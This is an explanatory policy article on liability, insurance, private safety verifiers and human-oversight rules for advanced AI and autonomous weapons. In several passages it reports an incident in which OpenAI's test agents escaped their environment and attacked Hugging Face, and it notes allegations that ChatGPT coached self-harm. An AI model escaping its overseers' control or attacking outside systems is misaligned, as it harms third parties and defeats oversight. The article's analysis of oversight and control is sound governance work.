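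Insurance can also make people less careful because someone else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh this effect. According to Trout, insurers have written safety codes, paid for research and even lobbied for stricter regulation of their customers, but they have also set prices too low to win business and encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information. Trout expects insurance to do the most good with rare, large accidents that hurt outsiders, because customers already punish a company whose product keeps failing.

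However, ordinary commercial cover is too small for accidents like these. If the developer with $20 billion in assets also bought $20 billion of insurance, it and its insurer would together have $40 billion at stake. The $50 million precaution would save them only $40 million, so they would still skip it. Trout recommends a law that pushes the leading developers into one specialized insurer for catastrophes, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. The law would forbid developers from using their own insurance subsidiaries to meet the requirement. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup in this business, though the company did not pay for the research.

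### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s, when private insurers could not cover the worst accident a reactor might cause. The US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Under the system that grew out of it, each operator buys private insurance, and if an accident exceeds that insurance, all the operators pay into a shared fund. The law caps their total liability, and victims depend on Congress for compensation beyond the cap. As *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) explains, nuclear liability regimes also channel claims to the operator and don't require proof of fault, so victims don't have to work out which supplier made a faulty part.

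*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes much the same for frontier AI. Developers alone would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, and they would have to insure against that liability. A pool is attractive because it puts more money at stake for each mistake. If five developers with $20 billion each pledged all of it, the group would have $100 billion to lose, and the $50 million precaution would be worth $100 million to them. Real pledges would be far smaller. But companies that pay for one another's accidents have a reason to watch one another, and after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants.

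Weil thinks the Price-Anderson Act is a poor model for AI because capping liability leaves the public with the risk that developers most need to bear. He argues that the arrangement made more sense for nuclear reactors, since regulators knew how to make them safe. His criticism is stronger if the main purpose of liability is to prevent catastrophe than if it is to make sure victims get paid.

The nuclear scheme also charged for risk crudely. According to *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), the fee for government cover depended on the plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower it by being careful. Trout suggests in the same paper that government act as insurer of last resort for AI and set premiums according to risk. These premiums could never pay a claim for a disaster that killed everyone, but they would work as a tax on dangerous behavior. Someone would still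 have to decide how dangerous each developer was and what counts as an "AI incident", which is harder to define than a reactor meltdown.

### What insurers exclude and sell

Without such a law, insurers have mostly been moving the other way. In 2025, Trout found that brokers expected ordinary business policies to pay for most of the AI mishaps so far, such as false statements by chatbots, because the wording didn't exclude them. The same policies almost certainly excluded warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which make up much of what people fear from advanced AI.

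In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, the main one lets insurers exclude physical injuries, property damage and wrongs such as defamation from a company's general liability policy if they arise from generative AI. The definition of generative AI, quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, includes any model trained on data that can create text, images or code, so it would include most AI agents. By July more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, according to a lawyer interviewed in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Some insurers have gone further and adopted what Lathrop GPM's *The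 AI Coverage Gap* calls absolute exclusions, which remove coverage for any loss that involves AI at all.

This could be the first half of the pattern seen with hacking, which insurers once covered by accident under policies that didn't mention it, then excluded, and then covered through separate cyber insurance. Fenwick sees AI following a similar path. Some AI insurance is already on sale. In 2025 the startup Armilla began selling cover, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by underperforming AI tools, and Trout's employer combines insurance for AI agents with an audit. Such policies may well make business software more dependable, but they are not aimed at catastrophe.

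In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its insurance had not fully covered even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Whether an exclusion improves control depends on whether the law requires developers to carry insurance. If it did, an insurer's refusal would stop a launch. While insurance is optional, the developer can launch without it, and the insurer has no further say in how the developer behaves.

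### Who can sue, and for what

The European Union has made the clearest change to the law. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software and AI as products and makes manufacturers liable for defects regardless of fault. People can also claim for psychological harm, as Inside Privacy notes. The directive gives claimants rights to see evidence and lets courts presume, in certain cases, that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, according to Linklaters' *The Product Liability Directive*. Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that only about a third had published draft laws.

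The directive would have done little for Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, and it covers only products that have been placed on the market or put into service, which probably excludes a model still being tested. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made negligence claims easier by letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so negligence claims over AI still depend on each country's law.

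In the United States, the Trump administration says it prefers liability to new rules. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the Hugging Face incident the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" and refused to give AI companies a liability shield. But it isn't clear that existing law would make anyone pay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, points out that the main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting by itself. In the same article, Weil warned that current law might hold nobody liable if an agent did something for which a person would be prosecuted.

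Several proposals in Congress would fill the gap, and they differ mainly in how much the victim has to prove:

- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, which is close to negligence.
- A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care.
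- The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes it as a minimum that would override state law only where the two conflict. A business that merely uses an AI system could ask to leave the case if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).
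- A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would create negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, but would also preempt state AI regulation, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* explains.

Rules like these can make causation easier to prove, but they don't identify whom a victim should sue. Hugging Face could name its attacker only after OpenAI came forward, and a victim of a less forthcoming developer might never find out who was responsible. Liability therefore depends on logs and a duty to report incidents, which have to come from regulation or an insurer's terms.

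State governments have started suing OpenAI under existing laws. Florida sued in June 2026 for product liability, negligence and deceptive practices. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued under consumer protection law. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), these eight states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to kill themselves, that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing, and that its rogue agents were a foreseeable danger. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

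Consumer protection law partly avoids the causation problem, because a state can usually win penalties by showing that a company misled people, without proving that its product caused a particular death. These claims can also be expensive for the defendant. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims from nearly every state over social media. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI lawsuit blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, counts around 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI and argues that bankruptcy is now a possibility. If so, OpenAI might already be partly judgment-proof, and later suits would deter it less than the first.

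Some plaintiffs want courts to act before harm occurs. Eight U.S. states have sued OpenAI, and a few of their demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless the company can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). In November, four nonprofit groups went further and asked a California court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks no damages, and it cites Anthropic's own warning about insurance as evidence that the danger is too large to pay for afterward. A judge who granted either request would have to find out whether the companies were complying, but courts have no staff who can inspect a frontier model.

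## The case for licensed private verifiers

A regulator could employ the inspectors that courts lack, but it would have to compete with AI companies to hire them, and they would need tests that nobody has invented yet. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want government to license private organizations to do the work instead. They proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Anthropic is one of the companies the scheme would regulate.

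### How a regulatory market works

Under traditional regulation, government sets both the goal a company must meet and the method for meeting it. Under performance-based regulation, government sets the goal and the company chooses the method. In a regulatory market, government sets the goal, but a private regulator chooses the method. Government licenses several of these regulators, and each company has to buy the services of one.

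Suppose the government decides that agents under test may reach outside computers in at most one run in a million. One private regulator might hire hackers to look for holes in the test environment, while another might sell software that checks every log and stops suspicious runs. Each gets a license if it can show that its method meets the target. The developer then picks one, presumably the cheaper or less disruptive. *Regulatory Markets* argues that private regulators would not compete on how safe the result is, because a regulator whose clients missed the target would lose its license.

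Private regulators could also have the power to punish their clients. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models such a market mathematically, lets them impose fines and revoke licences, as some existing private regulators do. American legislators' more cautious version is the independent verification organization (IVO), a government-licensed private body that checks whether a developer meets set safety outcomes. It can report developers but not punish them.

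### Why not let government run the tests?

Hadfield's main argument for licensed private verifiers is that adequate safety tests don't exist yet. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), she writes that researchers can learn a great deal by attacking a model but still can't say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. A regulation that prescribed tests now would probably prescribe bad ones. Several verifiers with paying customers could try different methods and abandon those that failed.

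Verifiers could also attract people and money that government can't. Hadfield notes that the best independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, which rely on whatever access they can negotiate. Compulsory verification would give them guaranteed access and a steady income. To address the shortage of government staff, the first federal draft would have let its AI agency pay experts above the normal federal scale.

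But if nobody knows how to test for catastrophic danger, government will struggle to tell which verifier's tests work. It could count agents that reach outside computers, but it can't wait to count catastrophes. Suppose two verifiers each have five clients. The careful one's clients each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the lax one's clients each have a 1% chance. If these risks are independent, the chances that each verifier has a clean record after ten years are

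careful: 0.999^50 ≈ 0.95

lax: 0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

The lax verifier's clients are ten times as dangerous, but the verifier would still more likely than not have a perfect record after a decade. It might also have more clients by then if it charged less.

### From opt-in schemes to Congress

Hadfield describes bills, studies and pilots in states from California to Connecticut. The state schemes deal with everyday risks, such as unreliable business agents or chatbots that might steer a teenager toward self-harm. Because joining is voluntary, companies need a reason to do it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting certified developers from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, and a California bill of the same year, SB 813, originally contained a similar provision. The public would then be trading some of the pressure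 that liability puts on developers for certification, which is worthwhile only if the verifier is strict.

Hadfield thinks catastrophic risks are too serious for verification to be optional. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American AI Act* (2026), which would have made verification compulsory for the largest developers. On July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, they introduced a revised version of the draft's frontier AI provisions as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. One co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited the agents' escape as the kind of incident that shouldn't be kept private, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

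Most of the verification scheme survived from the draft, though it now covers fewer companies:

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire a verifier | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| What the verifier checks | Whether the developer follows its safety framework, and whether the framework is adequate | Mainly whether the framework and safeguards are adequate; a separate auditor checks compliance each year |
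| Access | Unredacted records, staff and systems | The same |
| Reports | Every six months, to the government | At least every six months, with a redacted version for the public |
| Imminent catastrophic risk | Verifier tells attorneys general within seven days | Verifier tells the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, who may suspend the model |
| Court remedies | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and injunctions | The same |
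| Lawsuits against verifiers over catastrophes | Only for willful misconduct causing death or serious injury | The same |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| Duration | Three years | No end date |

The bill applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Commerce Department could raise that threshold but not lower it, even if later models became dangerous with less computing.

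The bill would have helped with the Hugging Face incident in at least one way. "Loss of control" of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt, and a developer must report one within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. Verification also covers models used only internally, so a verifier could have asked for the logs from OpenAI's test systems, though it might have been no better than OpenAI's own staff at interpreting them.

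### What happens when a verifier finds a problem

The verifier sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer can't withhold it from the department. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about any recommendations. The verifier then has a week to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough, and the department receives the opinion within 30 days of the original report. If the verifier later learns that an earlier finding no longer holds, it must report this within a week.

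The bill itself doesn't oblige the developer to carry out the recommendations. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, found the same gap in the draft, under which a developer could hire a verifier, open its records and then do nothing meaningful with the advice. Like the draft, the July bill leaves the department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. It also adds the emergency order, but only for imminent catastrophic risk. A developer with poor safeguards but no imminent catastrophic risk might have to do little more than answer the verifier's letters.

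Courts may not fill this gap. Hadfield wrote that under the draft, an attorney general could ask a court to block deployment of a product that a verifier found too dangerous. But the draft allowed only injunctions "ensuring compliance" with its provisions, and the bill uses the same words. A judge could certainly order a developer to hand over records, but it is much less clear whether a judge could stop a launch because the safeguards were inadequate.

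Verifiers can fail too, so the department must review their work before and after licensing them. To get a license, a verifier submits a plan of its tests and methods, and the department must find every part of it adequate. The department must revoke the license if the verifier departs significantly from the plan, loses its independence, or lets its methods become obsolete. It must also revoke the license if models the verifier approved turn out not to meet the safety standard. The July bill adds a sensible exception for a verifier that spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

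*Both eyes open* recommends a similar approach, which is to reward verifiers steadily and withhold the reward when they miss something they should have caught. It warns that if verifiers were rewarded only when they caught unsafe behavior, developers would adjust their behavior to how hard the verifiers were looking, and verifiers would have less reason to improve their methods.

To enforce such a rule, though, the department must be able to show that a verifier missed something. The bill's safety standard requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Two honest verifiers' estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred. In a regulatory market, government is supposed to set the outcome, but this standard leaves much of that job to the verifiers.

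### Where the bill stands

The bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan has since put forward a revised version of the bill that no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not joined it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use verification organizations, while a third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

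Outside auditing may begin sooner than that. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

### Can a verifier be strict with its own client?

Illinois already has a law requiring AI companies to hire outside auditors. Bullock expects the auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble, until only the chance of a lawsuit discourages companies from hiring one that approves everything. He thinks federal rules on licensing and conflicts of interest could prevent this. But both federal texts also shield verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes. That protection may be necessary to get anyone to take the job, since a verifier would be far less able than a developer to pay for a catastrophe, but it leaves the licensing rules as almost the only safeguard against lax audits.

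Credit rating agencies are the usual example of how private verifiers can fail. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that turned home loans into securities paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them, and could switch to a more generous agency. Regulations barred many institutions from holding securities without high ratings, so a high rating was valuable even if it was inaccurate. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and 83% of them were later downgraded. The government officially recognized the agencies, but this didn't make them strict. It is hard to say how much the banks' payments contributed to the inaccurate ratings, because the agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall.

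A randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much better evidence. The state required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the plants chose and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and, for two years, put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

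- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers measured the pollution again at a random sample of plants.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations in response, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from picking more honest people. The trial can't show which rule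 mattered most, because it introduced them all together.

The FRONTIER Act copies little of that package. The developer chooses its verifier and pays it. The bill forbids developers from tying an auditor's pay to the results, but that ban covers only the annual compliance audit, and the department would have to write its own conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers. Even a verifier paid a fixed fee has a reason to please a client it wants to keep, particularly if only about five companies are big enough to need a verifier. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* suggests making verifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many of them can come from the industry. Both are good ideas, but neither would reduce the verifier's need to keep its client.

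The bill comes closest to the trial on repeat checks. The department can order a new assessment to see whether it reproduces a verifier's findings, and could presumably ask a different verifier to do it. But these checks aren't random or routine. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the agency in charge of licensing, which the bill drops. Instead of the trial's bonus for accuracy, the bill uses the threat of losing a license. Congress's auditors would also report each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. This falls short of what Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls "truly independent verification".

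Congress could copy the trial more fully by having government assign verifiers at random, but verifiers would then no longer compete for customers, and that competition was supposed to produce better tests. Government could restore some competition by giving more work to verifiers whose findings held up on repeat checks. Even then, the engineers in Gujarat could measure pollution directly by putting a probe in the chimney, but AI verifiers have no such direct measure of danger. Repeating a test on an AI model can show whether the first verifier reported the result honestly, but not whether the test would detect a dangerous model.

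## The case for requiring a human overseer

A verifier can report whether a model is safe to release, but it can't check whether the model is right about a particular patient or job applicant. Lawmakers in many countries want a person to do that. On this view, each high-stakes use of AI needs a human overseer, someone who watches the system's output and has the competence and authority to overrule it.

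### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including ones that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or help run critical infrastructure. It divides responsibility for this oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

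- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something is wrong
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence against it
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

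Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If a bank buys software to screen loan applications, the vendor has to explain how to read a score and provide a way to reverse it. The bank has to choose a loan officer who understands both lending and the software, and let her overrule the software.

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd and matches it to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them wrongly accepted one false match in ten, only one in a hundred would get past both, provided their mistakes were independent. They probably wouldn't be, since both people would be looking at the same blurry photograph and might know that the software had rated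 the match as likely. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and those are the uses in which a false match can do the most harm.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but National Law Review reported that an amendment that came into force six days earlier delayed them until December 2, 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems. They start on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Even if Article 14 had been in full force, it would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the Act exempts testing before a system goes on the market.

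### South Korea, Vietnam and Malaysia

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026, so its oversight duty took effect well before Europe's. It requires companies to have people manage and supervise "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare, hiring and lending. But the act has nothing like Article 14's list of what those people must be able to do, and the penalties are small. A company that defies an order to comply can be fined at most 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. In Europe, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules will be €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

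Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, forbids anyone from disabling or obstructing the mechanisms that let people supervise an AI system and intervene in it. This addresses a problem that a rule about the system's design can miss. A vendor might follow such a rule by selling a hospital software that asks a doctor to confirm every unusual dose. The hospital might then remove that oversight by turning off the prompts because they slow down the ward.

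Under Malaysia's proposed right to human review, by contrast, a review would begin with a complaint from the person affected. Since 2018, the EU's data protection law has given Europeans a similar right to ask for human intervention in some fully automated decisions. Someone who reviews only contested cases can spend much longer on each, and the person complaining may supply facts the software never had. However, people can't contest a decision if they don't know that software made it, and they have little reason to contest a mistake in their favor. For example, a borrower who gets a loan he can't repay is unlikely to request a review until it is too late.

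### Human judgment in weapons

The EU Act does not cover military AI. In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible because the right amount of human involvement depends on the weapon and how a military uses it. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing where to switch on a weapon, for how long and against what kind of target.

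The directive also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. These reviews give the officials a chance to refuse, but the Pentagon can waive them when the military need is urgent. Limits on autonomous weapons later became part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

The main international forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. A group of government experts spent three years drafting possible rules for weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the July 2026 draft would maintain human control by having militaries keep each weapon under a responsible chain of command, limit things like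 its targets, area and number of attacks, make sure only a human could change its mission, and be able to deactivate it.

The group adopted a weaker version in early September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reported that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes, and that the final text no longer mentioned ethics or required weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The loss of the predictability requirement matters most for control, because a commander who decides only when to switch a weapon on has to know what it will do afterward.

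Seven countries, with Austria and Brazil among the leaders, then asked the treaty's review conference in November to start negotiating binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported this or were open to it, but under the consensus rule the United States, Russia and other opponents could block it. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the conference instead gave the experts until the end of 2028 to write an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty.

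### Why governments argue over the wording

Governments debated for much of the final week of expert talks whether to write "human judgment and control" or "control and human judgment", because they thought the order would affect what their armed forces had to do. An automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records their reasons.

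Israel objected that the phrase "human judgment and control" suggests someone must supervise the weapon throughout its operation. It argued that people can also exercise judgment beforehand, when they design the weapon, choose its settings and decide to activate it. Britain added that human action is only one of several kinds of control that keep a weapon within the law. Pakistan replied that if "human" describes only the judgment, a reader could conclude that a machine may control itself.

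Norway also preferred the original order but was willing to accept the new one if the rest of the text preserved what it meant by human control. It worried more about a sentence implying that a decision before activation is always enough. The laws of war require attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, so a commander may have to reconsider when circumstances change. Norway and several other countries therefore wanted people to be able to act on their judgment while the weapon is operating. Singapore doubted that this was feasible in air defense, where a missile may arrive within seconds. Norway answered that it wasn't asking for constant control, only that someone be able to apply a new judgment to the weapon when the law requires one.

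Pakistan distinguished between requiring commanders to take care and requiring them to have the capacity to control their weapons. If the rule requires only care, a commander who thinks hard before launching a weapon has complied, even if nobody could call it back. Requiring capacity would make some weapons illegal however careful the commander is. Governments that already have such weapons, or want them, therefore have a reason to read the rule as requiring only care.

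The wording "control and human judgment" prevailed, and Türkiye put on record that it read the phrase as setting no new legal standard and requiring no constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", but it accepts that people need not directly control the weapon as long as they can control its effects in a particular attack. Russia also says that human control is important but wants each state to choose its form, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, so almost any weapon could meet the requirement.

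### Nuclear launch

Governments have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use them. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The 2022 commitment is broader, because "informing" covers the warnings that reach a leader as well as the order to launch. A president could make the final decision personally and still have little control if software had filtered the evidence and left six minutes to act on it. Both commitments are political statements that give other countries no way to check compliance. They may have been easier to make because no leader wants to give up this decision, whereas a general may well want a drone that keeps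 fighting after the enemy has jammed its radio link.

### Dignity, responsibility and a last check

Supporters of human oversight give three main reasons, only one of which depends on people being good at catching mistakes. The first is dignity. An ICRC expert quoted in Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) objected that weapons which target people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". A milder version applies to a rejected job applicant, who may feel entitled to have a person consider her reasons even if the software would make fewer errors. Critics can answer that artillery shells are just as mechanical, but someone at least decided to fire the shell at its victims, whereas an autonomous weapon may select a person whom nobody had in mind. The argument supports a ban on some weapons better than it supports requiring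 a reviewer who does little for anyone's dignity by glancing at a screen.

Another good reason to require an overseer is that someone should answer for the result. Panama told the expert group that human control is necessary to establish who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime. This is the tracing condition from the philosophical account of control. But the overseer may take the blame for a system that other people designed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking away from the road and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators also criticized Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to trust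 the automation, but prosecutors did not criminally charge the company.

The most practical reason is that a person may notice what the machine has missed. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because ground radar showed nothing and a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use for a while and then return to ordinary service. A person who looked again might stop a weapon that still had the bus on its target list from killing the passengers.

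Petrov's case is more useful as a guide to what an overseer needs than as evidence of how often overseers succeed. He knew the warning system was new and didn't fully trust it, he could compare its report with a separate source, and he understood the situation well enough to find the report implausible. People remember the case because it was so unusual, so it doesn't show how often other overseers would do the same.

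### A reviewer with seventy-two seconds

Most laws that require an overseer don't guarantee these conditions. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse, because an agency may use the reviewer to justify software it should never have bought. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Article 14 for relying on oversight without evidence that it works. Experiments can test whether oversight works, but the law would be incomplete even if people were excellent reviewers, because it leaves reviewers' working conditions largely to the companies.

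If the bank's loan officer signs off her four hundred recommendations in an eight-hour day without a break, she has 72 seconds for each. If she is competent, well trained, aware of automation bias and able to reverse any decision, the bank could argue that it has met every specific requirement in Articles 14 and 26, since neither sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases. Rosenbacke and colleagues think people need information, authority, independence and time for institutional control. The articles deal with the first two but don't mention the others. Until someone sues, the bank won't know whether a court would read independence and time into the requirements that oversight be "effective" and that the deployer support its overseers.

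What the officer sees is nearly as important. If her screen shows only a score and the software's explanation for it, she can check whether the explanation sounds sensible, but not whether the software has overlooked something. Article 14 requires that she be able to interpret the output, but doesn't clearly entitle her to any other evidence. Its provision on automation bias is also rather weak. The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out that it requires providers to make awareness of the bias possible, although the bias also comes from the system's design and the conditions in which people use it. Making a tired officer aware of the bias won't give her more time to question the software's output.

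In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers should first decide what the human overseer is there to do. An overseer meant to correct errors needs time and independent evidence. One meant to treat rejected applicants with respect needs to meet them, and one meant to take responsibility needs enough power to deserve it. If a law gives one employee all three jobs without saying so, the employee will probably do none of them well.

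Courts can sometimes look past the formal presence of a reviewer. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally decides. The same year, an Amsterdam appeals court found that Uber's human review of decisions to deactivate drivers was little more than symbolic. These rulings came under data protection law, but judges could take the same approach to Article 14. However, they would be examining one company's practice after the fact, and it would be simpler for a regulator to set a minimum in advance.

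If the bank had to give each application ten minutes, it would need more than eight loan officers to do the work one does now, and it would lose much of the saving that made the software worth buying.

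## The case for government testing and power to block

A loan officer might catch a bad decision about one borrower, but she can't tell whether the model behind her software would break out of a test environment. Someone has to test for that before people rely on the model. At present the developer does most of the testing and also decides whether the results are good enough. Supporters of government testing object to this arrangement because the danger falls mostly on the public. They want the state to ensure that someone competent has tested the most capable models, and to have the power to block any model that fails.

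### The disclosure laws

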